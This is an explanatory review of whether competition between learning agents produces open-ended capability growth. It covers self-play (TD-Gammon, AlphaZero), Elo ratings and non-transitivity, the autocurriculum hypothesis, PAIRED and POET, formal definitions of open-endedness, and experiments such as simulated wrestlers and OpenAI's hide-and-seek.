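# Autocurricula and non-transitivity: does competition between learning agents produce open-ended growth in capability?

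## Learning by playing other learners: the basic ideas

In competitive multi-agent learning, agents improve by playing against one another. Because the opponents are learning too, the task each agent faces changes during training. The standard example is a chess program that trains against copies of itself. In its first games its opponent moves at random, and millions of games later its opponent is stronger than any human.

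An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of challenges that learners generate for one another, with no designer choosing them. It might make competition *open-ended*, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable, with no fixed endpoint. Some games, however, are *non-transitive*, or cyclic: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In such a game, each new agent might beat the one before it and still be no better than its distant ancestors.

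Investors now have a stake in which of these happens. David Silver, the lead author of the work on the game-playing program AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind and launched the London company Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence with the methods behind such programs. Its April 2026 funding round valued it at 5 billion dollars, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*.

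### Policies, rewards and games

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent improves its policy by trial and error. It observes a situation, acts, and receives a number, the *reward*, that measures how well it did. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. The reward often comes late. For example, a backgammon player makes dozens of moves before winning or losing, and the learning algorithm then has to work out which moves contributed to the result. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) calls this the temporal credit assignment problem.

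A second learner complicates this, because each agent's reward depends on what the other does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the environment then looks unstable to each agent. A move that won last week may lose today, even though the rules are the same. Game theory has terms for such situations, and rock-paper-scissors can illustrate all the ones needed here.

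A game is *zero-sum* when the players' rewards always add up to zero, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. A *payoff matrix* lists the result of every pairing. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the player who chooses the row in rock-paper-scissors receives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

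A *best response* is the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock. It is also the best response to an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, rock averages 0 against this second opponent and scissors averages −1/4. Paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so it averages +1/4, much less than the +1 it averages against the first opponent.

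An opponent who notices that a player favors paper will switch to scissors. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of policies, possibly random mixtures, from which no player gains by deviating alone. No pair of fixed moves in rock-paper-scissors is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always do better by switching. The equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, then rock earns $s - p$ on average, paper earns $r - s$, and scissors earns $p - r$. These averages add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the player can exploit the opponent by choosing that move. All three are zero only when $r = p = s = 1/3$.

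Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors is safe but weak. A player who chooses moves at random breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who always plays rock. Being good at the game can therefore mean at least two things: being hard to exploit, or succeeding against a wide range of opponents. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, chose the second as the target for their simulated robots, reasoning that equilibrium solutions do not necessarily perform well.

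The same kind of matrix can describe chess or Go if each row and column stands for a whole policy, meaning a complete program for playing the game, rather than a single move. Each entry is then the average result of the row's program against the column's program. Zhang and colleagues call this larger game the *meta-game*. The full matrix for Go is too large to write out, so a training run explores it a few rows at a time.

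### The self-play loop

*Self-play* means training an agent against copies of itself, current or past. The set of agents against which new ones train is the *population*. Zhang and colleagues sort the existing algorithms within a general scheme, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. Start with a population that holds one policy, usually a random one.
2. Pick an opponent from the population. In the simplest version this is the learner's own latest copy.
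3. Play a batch of games and record the positions, moves and results.
4. Adjust the learner's policy so that it does better against that opponent, which moves it some way towards a best response.
5. Add the new policy to the population, measure how the members do against one another, decide from the results how often each should serve as an opponent, and return to step 2.

The loop needs no human teacher and no record of human games. It also provides a suitable opponent. A beginner who played only grandmasters would learn little from losing every game, while a strong player who met only beginners would soon win without effort. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) observe in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that a copy of the learner is neither too strong nor too weak, and that it shares the learner's faults, so learning to exploit them also creates pressure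 to correct them.

TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program from the early 1990s, was the first striking success. Its neural network took in a board position and estimated how the game would end. The program played both sides, choosing whichever legal move led to the position with the best estimate for the side moving. After each move, the learning algorithm shifted the estimate for the earlier position towards the estimate for the next one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. The network's weights were random at the start, so its early play was random too, and those games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal human game.

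Even so, within a few thousand games the networks had learned elementary tactics such as hitting an exposed enemy piece. After 200,000 games the best network that saw only the raw board had reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. The later, stronger versions had some human help, as Tesauro also gave them Neurogammon's hand-designed descriptions of a position. Version 2.1 lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. For about 30 years nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls with a risky advance called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces instead, and within a few years slotting had almost vanished from tournaments.

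Tesauro attributed part of this success to the dice. Random rolls lead to positions that neither copy would have aimed for, so the network trains on a wide range of them. He warned that in a game without chance, a program playing itself might train on only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Earlier researchers had encountered this problem in checkers and Go.

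*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) described AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess starting from random play and the rules alone. For each position, its network produces a probability for every move and a forecast of the result. The program uses both to guide a search through possible continuations before it moves. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen unaided, so training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices. Training also shifts the forecast towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then guides a better search in the next round of games. Chess has no dice, but random noise in the choice of moves during training partly serves the same purpose as dice in backgammon.

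AlphaZero always played against its latest version. In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, the best version so far generated the training games, and a new version replaced it only after winning 55 percent of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and still overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of chess training. The full chess training took about nine hours on some 5,000 specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preprint of the same work, put the number of chess training games at 44 million.

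Researchers have since applied these methods beyond board games. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements in a formal language, combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search algorithms, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that Google's latest Gemini models use some of the same techniques. Levine (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, replaces human text altogether. One model proposes small computer programs, a second learns to predict their output, and the second model's predictions on natural data improve steadily with more computation.

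### Elo ratings

Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaZero's progress as a curve of *Elo ratings*, the system that chess players use to rank themselves. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the probability that one player beats the other. If A has rating $r_A$ and B has rating $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}.$$

Under Elo, a player has an expected score of 50 percent against an equally rated opponent. A lead of 100 points raises it to 64 percent, 200 points to 76 percent and 400 points to 91 percent. The scale of 400 in the formula is a convention. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) notes that the chess federation FIDE uses 400 while football's FIFA uses 600, so the same lead predicts a smaller advantage in football.

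After each game, the rule takes a player's actual score (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), subtracts the probability of winning that the formula gave, and adds a fixed multiple of the difference to the player's rating. With a multiple of 16, the value used in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026), a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 4 points for a win and loses about 12 for a loss. The system can therefore rate thousands of players even if most of them have never played each other.

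Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction, so researchers need an outside reference to fix the scale. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament among snapshots from different stages of training and one established program, and used that program's publicly known rating as the anchor. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) had a better anchor for the board game Hex, because a program called MoHex plays it perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine. Perfect play is rated zero, and every weaker player has a negative rating.

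The formula makes the strong assumption that one number per player is enough to predict results. It gives the odds that A beats B as $10^{(r_A - r_B)/400}$ to 1, and these odds multiply along a chain of players. If A is a 10-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 10-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 100-to-1 favourite over C, even if A and C have never played. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, note that, in general, a single skill number implies that "more likely to win against" is a transitive relation. A game in which one such number determines who beats whom is a *transitive game*. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, so no set of ratings can describe which move beats which.

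### Two claims about competition

The first claim to test is that competition keeps creating new problems for the players to solve. When one player finds a better strategy, the other must learn to counter it, which gives the first player a new problem, and both become more skilful with each exchange. The second claim is that competition can lead learners back to strategies they have already used. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner trains, at each step, a best response to its previous version. Starting from rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, even though each version wins every game against the one before.

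Leibo and colleagues make both claims in the paper that introduced the autocurriculum as a hypothesis about where innovation comes from. They expected competition to produce long sequences of new challenges in rich games such as Go and chess, but conceded that nothing guarantees this. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the process "endlessly chases its own tail".

Their term for the productive case, "arms race", comes from evolutionary biology. Dawkins and Krebs defined it in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) as a runaway escalation in which an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, provokes a counter-adaptation in another, such as its prey, and so on. This is the biological form of the first claim. But Dawkins and Krebs also listed four ways that arms races end.

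One side may drive the other to extinction. The closest equivalent in machine learning is an agent that loses every game whatever it tries, so its rewards no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones. This danger is much greater when two separate populations train against each other than in self-play, where the agent plays a copy of itself.

One side may reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. For example, once a program plays Hex perfectly on a small board, no opponent can make it play better.

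Both sides may also reach a *mutual local optimum*, where neither can gain by a small change. Dawkins and Krebs gave the example of flowers and the bees that visit them. The situation resembles a Nash equilibrium, except that a large change might still benefit one side. A process that improves by small steps will not find such a change.

The race may also cycle forever. Simione and Nolfi describe how this can happen between two populations. The first uses strategy A, which beats the second population's B. The second switches to C, which beats A, and the first answers with D, which beats C. If B beats D, the second population goes back to B, the first goes back to A, and the cycle repeats. Biologists have found such cycles in wild side-blotched lizards.

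## The argument that competition supplies an endless curriculum

Leibo and colleagues begin with a Go player who has no opponent and tries to surround as much territory as possible by placing black stones on an empty 19-by-19 board. The best solution is to line the edge, which takes 72 stones and encloses the other 289 points. Once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one to block Black's expansion, the exercise becomes Go, a game that people have studied for millennia.

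From this they built a general argument, meant to cover evolution and human history as well as machine learning. In outline:

1. A learner's environment puts a ceiling on its ability.
2. Researchers can raise the ceiling by designing more environments, but they cannot keep this up indefinitely.
3. When several learners share an environment, each one's learning changes it for the others, so nobody has to design the next problem.
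4. The resulting problems suit the learner's current level.
5. The problems keep being new, and their solutions build on one another.

The word "endless" depends on the last premise, and it is the one they were least sure of.

### Fixed environments and the price of new ones

A simple environment probably limits what an agent can learn. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent in a small, unchanging world settles into repeating the same actions in the same situations. Its data stop varying and its learning stagnates, even though it can go on producing data for as long as the computer runs.

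But the ceiling on what an agent can learn from a fixed environment can be high. A program that checks mathematical proofs never changes, yet an agent training against it will not run out of theorems to prove. The example of the solitary Go player makes the premise look stronger than it is, because lining the edge of a board is an easy task.

Leibo and colleagues call the labour of building environments the "problem problem". In 2019 they were thinking of three-dimensional virtual worlds, which take as much work to build as video games. AI companies now buy environments from suppliers. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, counts more than 35 of them. A working replica of a single website, where an agent can practise ordering food, often costs about 20,000 dollars, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025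 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over 1 billion dollars on environments within a year. These figures show that the problem problem is real and expensive, but also that designers with enough money can raise the ceiling much further than the 2019 argument suggested.

### How one player's change becomes another's problem

Learners change one another's surroundings. Leibo and colleagues give the example of early photosynthesisers, which filled the atmosphere with the oxygen that many later organisms need. A learner learns from such a change only if it poses a *challenge* to the learner's policy, which they define as a change in that policy's value relative to other policies.

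Suppose that when the row player follows strategy A, the column player gets the same reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing. If the row player switches to strategy B, and the column player's options now give different rewards, the column player has something to learn. By contrast, in a game where one policy is best whatever the others do, another player's switch doesn't change what there is to learn.

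Leibo and colleagues distinguish the *strategic choice*, such as whether to attack or defend, from the *implementation policy*, which carries out that choice through a sequence of elementary actions. Carrying out a choice is easy in rock-paper-scissors but harder in most games. A football team that decides to attack down the left wing, for example, still has to run, pass and shoot. When one side changes strategy, the other must learn to implement a new response. Leibo and colleagues expect such a change to produce innovation when it frees a learner from a local optimum.

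This distinction complicates the comparison with rock-paper-scissors. Two football teams might repeat the same cycle of strategies but execute each one better every time. Leibo and colleagues wrote only that the implementations may differ from cycle to cycle while the underlying challenges repeat. They did not argue that the implementations improve.

Changing opponents may also ease a standard difficulty in reinforcement learning. An agent must normally divide its effort between *exploiting* the best policy it has found and *exploring* others that might be better. An agent that only exploits tends to get stuck. If its opponents are also learning, however, it can keep following its rewards and still encounter new situations, because their behavior changes. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". For example, a simulated predator that always catches its prey by the same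 route has no reason to try another until the prey learns to dodge. A slightly different route may then bring more reward.

The mechanism works only while some small change of policy still earns more reward. If the prey becomes so fast that every route similar to the predator's current one also fails, the predator can no longer learn from its rewards which way to adjust. It must then find a different kind of behaviour by chance, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that for complex behaviours this may take too long for any learning to occur.

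### Challenges from rivals and challenges within a group

All the examples so far involve *exogenous* challenges, which come from outside the learner. Leibo and colleagues also describe *endogenous* challenges, which arise inside a group when its members compete or fail to coordinate. Cancer is an endogenous challenge to an animal's body because some cells multiply at the expense of the rest. A single chess program has no members, so self-play gives it only exogenous challenges.

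Endogenous challenges are often *social dilemmas*, in which each member gains by doing something that harms the group. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow brings its owner 1 unit of income but eats grass worth 0.2 to each of the ten herders. The owner gains 0.8 overall, while the group loses 1. If everybody adds cows, the pasture is ruined.

The herders could agree to a fine of 1 for adding a cow, which removes the incentive to add one, but somebody has to enforce it. If enforcing the fine lowers a herder's payoff by 0.3 and stopping one cow saves that herder only 0.2 in grass, every herder would rather leave the job to someone else. The solution to the first social dilemma has created a second. The group might pay a watchman, but then someone must check that the watchman does the job. Leibo and colleagues suggest that such a chain could continue without end, with each solution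 requiring a more elaborate institution.

Leibo and colleagues had some experimental support for the early links in the chain. In one earlier simulation, some agents learned to punish others that took too much from a shared resource. The claim that the chain never ends is a conjecture. Other researchers have built models in which it stops, for instance because punishing others does the punisher little harm. Leibo and colleagues reply that these models make unrealistic assumptions, such as that monitoring others takes little effort, but they list stating their own claim formally as an open question.

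### Problems of the right difficulty

Self-play guarantees the learner an equally skilled opponent, but other forms of competition do not. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tested an opponent that designs the environment. One agent, which could see only the squares around it, had to find its way to a goal in a grid. A second learner, the adversary, chose where to place the agent, the goal and the obstacles.

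In one version, the adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's. Such an adversary maximizes its reward by walling off the goal. The agent then fails whatever it does, so it learns nothing. Agents trained this way progressed about as far as agents trained on random layouts.

The alternative, called PAIRED, adds a third learner, the *antagonist*, which attempts the same mazes as the original agent, the *protagonist*. The adversary's reward is the difference between their scores:

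$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}).$$

Both agents fail in an impossible maze, so the adversary earns nothing for building one. It earns most from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If faster solutions also score higher, the adversary does best by building the easiest of these mazes, because the antagonist solves it fastest. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes.

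PAIRED agents learned to solve steadily longer mazes. Dennis and colleagues then tested them on human-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained with the purely hostile adversary and none for agents trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the other two groups in none. Competition therefore does not guarantee problems of the right difficulty, and an opponent that can make success impossible needs a reward that discourages it from doing so.

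In an autocurriculum, the problems are a by-product of learners pursuing their own goals. PAIRED is not strictly an autocurriculum, because researchers gave one learner the job of setting problems. In a *designed curriculum*, a person or a fixed rule decides in advance what the learner will practise.

| | What produces the next problem | What controls its difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Designed curriculum | A researcher | The researcher's judgement |
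| Environment generator | An algorithm | A filter or reward that researchers wrote |
| Autocurriculum | The other learners | The other learners' current skill |

Another environment generator, POET, has no hostile adversary. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used it to train simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It begins with one walker on flat ground and repeats three steps:

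1. Make random changes to courses whose walkers already do well. Discard any new course on which the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and give priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones.
2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Test walkers on one another's courses, and replace any walker that a newcomer outperforms.

Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same learning algorithm. A course counted as solved when a walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. The best scores in five attempts at each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling over.

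A later version of the system also outperformed a designed curriculum. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) took courses that the system had solved and trained other walkers to approach each one gradually, starting on flat ground and making the terrain harder in steps of 2 percent. With the same computing budget, these walkers could solve courses from early in a POET run but did far worse on those from the middle and end. The test somewhat favours POET because it used only courses that POET had solved, but it supports the idea that a good sequence of problems can make otherwise unreachable skills learnable, and that people cannot always guess the sequence.

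The 2019 POET paper also contains an objection to autocurricula. In most competitive training, the opponents change but the task does not. However long two programs play Go, neither will learn to write poetry or invent mathematics. A program can learn far more with an opponent than alone, but the rules of Go still limit what it can learn. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the environment must change too.

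### What "open-ended" means

Judging whether problems "keep being new" requires a definition of new. The most widely discussed recent definition comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Hughes also co-wrote the 2019 paper on autocurricula.

They consider a system that produces a sequence of *artifacts* $X_1, X_2, \ldots$. In self-play, these can be the successive policies that training produces. An *observer* studies the artifacts up to time $t$ and then predicts a later one, $X_T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error in that prediction, according to a measure fixed in advance. The system is *novel* if

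$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In other words, suppose the observer stops studying at some point. However hard a future artifact is to predict, a still harder one comes later. The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that further study always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended, for that observer, if it is both novel and learnable.

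Random noise is not open-ended. An observer watching a television that shows only static can learn the statistics of the static, but after that every future frame is equally unpredictable, so none is novel. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that is repeatedly switched to an unrelated kind of noise. The observer can keep being surprised, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

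A repeating cycle fails too. If a learner's policies run rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, an observer soon spots the pattern and predicts every later policy without error. This depends, however, on what the observer is trying to predict. Neural networks that play the same strategy on two different passes through the cycle may differ in millions of parameters, so an observer trying to predict the parameters might find each pass new even though the strategies repeat.

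Whether competition is open-ended in a finite game with a perfect strategy depends on who is observing and for how long. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows perfect Go and predicts how often each version of AlphaZero will win against it. Nothing AlphaZero produces is novel to the oracle. AlphaGo, an earlier program, kept surprising human experts, who improved by studying its games, so for them it counts as open-ended. An average player also finds AlphaZero's policies surprising but eventually can no longer learn from them, and the process then stops being open-ended for that player.

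No learner can keep finding new deterministic policies for Go forever, because a finite game has only finitely many. Hughes and colleagues therefore distinguish *infinitely* open-ended systems from *finitely* open-ended ones, which are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example of the finite kind is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated world. It kept showing new abilities for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off. A very long cycle could also appear finitely open-ended if observation ended before the cycle began to repeat.

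Researchers have adopted the definition even though it depends on an observer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) acknowledges the subjectivity but uses the definition as one that suits machine learning well. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a way to train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and argues that the method satisfies the definition. Hughes and colleagues answer the charge of subjectivity by arguing that, once the observer is fixed, anyone can measure how well that observer predicts.

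### Endless novelty and endless growth

A chess program that invented a new style of play every week could satisfy the definition without ever getting stronger. Each style would have to surprise observers and make sense in light of the earlier ones, but the definition doesn't require skill to increase.

Artificial life researchers had earlier argued over a similar gap. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor (2020) responded to a paper in which Hintze presented a simple evolving computer system and claimed that it met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. Hintze concluded that researchers should concentrate on defining complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

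Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make the objection directly. An agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. They propose a definition based on useful information instead, and work it out for *bandits*, which are simple environments where an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and $A$ for the agent's action. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level $\rho$ is

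$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\,\geq\,\rho} I(\theta; A),$$

where $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for the action and $I(\theta;A)$ measures how much information about the environment the choice of action reflects. The bit-equivalent is thus the least information with which an agent could reach that reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this quantity, averaged over its run so far, grow in proportion to time.

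A bandit with a finite number of actions never qualifies. With 1,000 levers, about 10 bits of information are enough to identify the best one, and more knowledge can't improve the choice. Zhu and Van Roy show that many bandits with infinitely many actions don't qualify either.

Their example of an open-ended environment is in effect an infinite row of switches. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward when it is on. These amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six helps. A standard algorithm that considers all the switches at once turns on far too many bad ones, and its expected reward falls without limit. An agent that only ever considers the first 100 switches can use at most 100 bits, while one that gradually considers more keeps improving.

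Learning can continue forever even in a variant of this environment where every reward is 0 or 1, so a bounded score, such as a win rate, does not by itself prevent endless learning. The example also weakens the first premise of the autocurriculum argument, because here a solitary learner in a fixed environment never runs out of things to learn.

The definition does not transfer easily to self-play. AlphaZero starts with the rules of chess, which determine the best moves. In the information-theoretic sense, it therefore has nothing to learn about the game, and its gains during training come from computation. A definition of endless growth that covered such programs would have to measure something other than information. Zhu and Van Roy name environments that change over time as a next step.

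### Whether solutions build on one another

Leibo and colleagues asked whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to solve the "problem problem", and answered "Perhaps not." One reason was the risk of cycling. Another was that other animals also compete with rivals and face conflicts within their groups. If such competition and conflict were enough for innovations to accumulate, other apes should have technology too.

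Their proposed explanation is that humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets them keep an innovation after the challenge that prompted it has passed. The authors also describe two feedback loops that might have built on this memory. In one, a growing population competes harder for resources, which prompts innovations. People copy the successful ones, and the population grows further. A large population is also less likely to lose a skill when a single master craftsman dies.

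In the other loop, groups punish their most aggressive members. Over generations, people become more tolerant of strangers and communication improves. Better communication makes it easier to agree on whom to punish, so the group can support more elaborate institutions. Both loops combine a source of new challenges with a way of keeping the solutions, whereas competition supplies only the challenges. In machine learning, the closest equivalent to cultural memory is a store of past opponents.

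Even a species with culture can reach a limit. Gavrilets and Vose, in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, modelled the theory that human intelligence evolved through an arms race in social scheming. In their model, brain capacity and learning ability undergo a runaway increase, which then levels off because large brains also have disadvantages for their owners. The process takes 10,000 to 20,000 generations.

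Later versions of the autocurriculum argument acknowledge such limits. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) holds that an autocurriculum could in theory allow unbounded innovation, limited only by the strategies the environment permits and the agents' capacity to learn. Those two limits bring back the ceiling that the argument started from. In 2024, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, went further, writing that arms races alone produce only limited innovation, that two-player zero-sum games eventually stop providing new experience, and that multi-agent algorithms of the time still failed to make innovations compound.

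POET is a useful test of how much progress memory alone can sustain, because it stores old courses and passes successful walkers from one course to another. Wang and colleagues measured its progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every walker produced so far and that the system later solved. In the original version, this count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds of training. A few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, described each course, and by then the system had run out of new combinations worth trying. The enhanced version used small neural networks to draw far more varied terrain, and its count was still rising at 60,000 rounds, but Wang and colleagues expected it to level off once there was no new terrain left that a two-legged walker could physically cross.

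## Experiments in which competition produced new skills

POET's walkers learned from obstacle courses that an algorithm generated. In other experiments, the learners' opponents posed the problems, and agents learned to wrestle, build forts and drive. In each case, the skill might be due more to something other than competition, such as a rich simulator, a direct reward for the skill, or a great deal of computation. The cleanest test would stop the opponents from learning and keep everything else the same. The best-known experiments mostly offer less direct evidence.

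### Evolved creatures and simulated wrestlers

In 1994 Karl Sims, of the computer company Thinking Machines, evolved creatures made of rectangular blocks in a simulated physical world. A creature's genes determined both its body and the circuit that moved its joints. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If they finished at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the cube, the first creature scored

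$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2},$$

so it gained by getting close to the cube and also by keeping its rival away. Most runs had two species that competed only with each other. In each generation, every creature faced the other species' previous champion, and the best fifth survived to reproduce. A run of 100 generations with 300 creatures took about four hours on a 32-processor supercomputer.

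Creatures reached the cube by falling onto it, rolling, crawling like inchworms or, in a few cases, walking. Some then evolved ways to deal with a rival, such as pushing it away or covering the cube. The overall winner batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead passed between species many times, while in others one species stayed ahead throughout.

Sims had no overall measure of success and judged the results subjectively. He had also evolved swimming and walking creatures by selecting for those behaviours directly, so competition was not necessary for locomotion. Blocking a rival is better evidence that competition produced a new skill, because blocking has no use without an opponent. But most creatures behaved in much the same way whatever their opponent did.

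*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) later used reinforcement learning to train four-legged "ants" and two-legged humanoids in four similar contests: a race to opposite goals, a game in which one agent blocks the other's path, sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout. The main reward came at the end of each game, usually 1,000 points for winning and −1,000 for losing. An agent that cannot stand up will almost never win by chance, so for the first 10 to 15 percent of training the researchers also rewarded basics such as standing and moving forward.

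Humanoid wrestlers learned a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. One learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. Penalty takers feinted left and right, and runners ducked under a blocker's raised arm.

As a control, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept the reward for basic skills throughout. These agents lost clearly to those trained mainly to win. In sumo, they just stood and moved towards the centre of the ring. This shows that rewarding victory matters, but it does not isolate the effect of competition, because both groups trained against learning opponents. Reward design also shaped some skills. Goalkeepers earned an extra 500 points for touching the ball and another 500 for staying on their feet, which made their saves look more realistic.

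The choice of training opponents also affected performance. Humanoid wrestlers that always trained against the latest opponent won 25 percent of their games against wrestlers trained in other ways. Those that trained against random opponents from the more recent half of the training history won 63 percent. After very long training, agents tended to play well against one particular opponent but poorly against unfamiliar ones.

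The wrestlers' skills did help in one task outside the game. Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo agent to simulated wind and compared it with an agent that had trained alone to walk. The sumo agent stayed up for an average of 372 time steps in the weakest wind and 123 in the strongest, compared with 179 and 95 for the walker. But sumo training rewards an agent for staying upright when pushed, and the walking training didn't, so an agent trained alone against random shoves would have been a fairer comparison.

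### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with random walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

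After that, the hiders earned 1 point per time step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Agents also lost points for straying too far from the play area, but nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps. The agents trained by self-play and went through six stages:

| Strategy | Who found it | Total episodes played |
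|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both teams | Early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into the fort with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking the boxes as well | Hiders | After box surfing |

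Baker and colleagues had not expected a fifth strategy, since the fourth seemed to leave the seekers without tools. The seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, ride it to the fort and jump in. They moved the box by holding on to it and pushing themselves forward, which the simulator allowed even when their feet were off the ground.

The hiders responded by locking every unused box before building their shelter. Teams divided this work, and three hiders locked 36 percent more boxes than one hider did. Teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had discovered this defence. The agents developed no seventh strategy. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the environment has a bounded set of strategies and that agents would probably not get past six unless it was changed. But they had earlier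 guessed, wrongly, that progress would end at four, so such a limit is hard to identify in advance.

### What drove the progression

The order in which the strategies appeared is good evidence that competition caused them, because each strategy made the next one useful. Hiders gain nothing by locking away the ramps until seekers use them, and seekers don't need surfing while ramps are freely available.

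Baker and colleagues also compared competition with *intrinsic motivation*, which rewards an agent for exploring. Count-based exploration, for example, rewards an agent more for reaching situations it has rarely visited. An agent learned to navigate and moved the boxes a lot when the researchers counted only box positions, but agents moved boxes much less when the count also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe. Rewarding agents for observations that a neural network predicted badly did only slightly better than counting everything.

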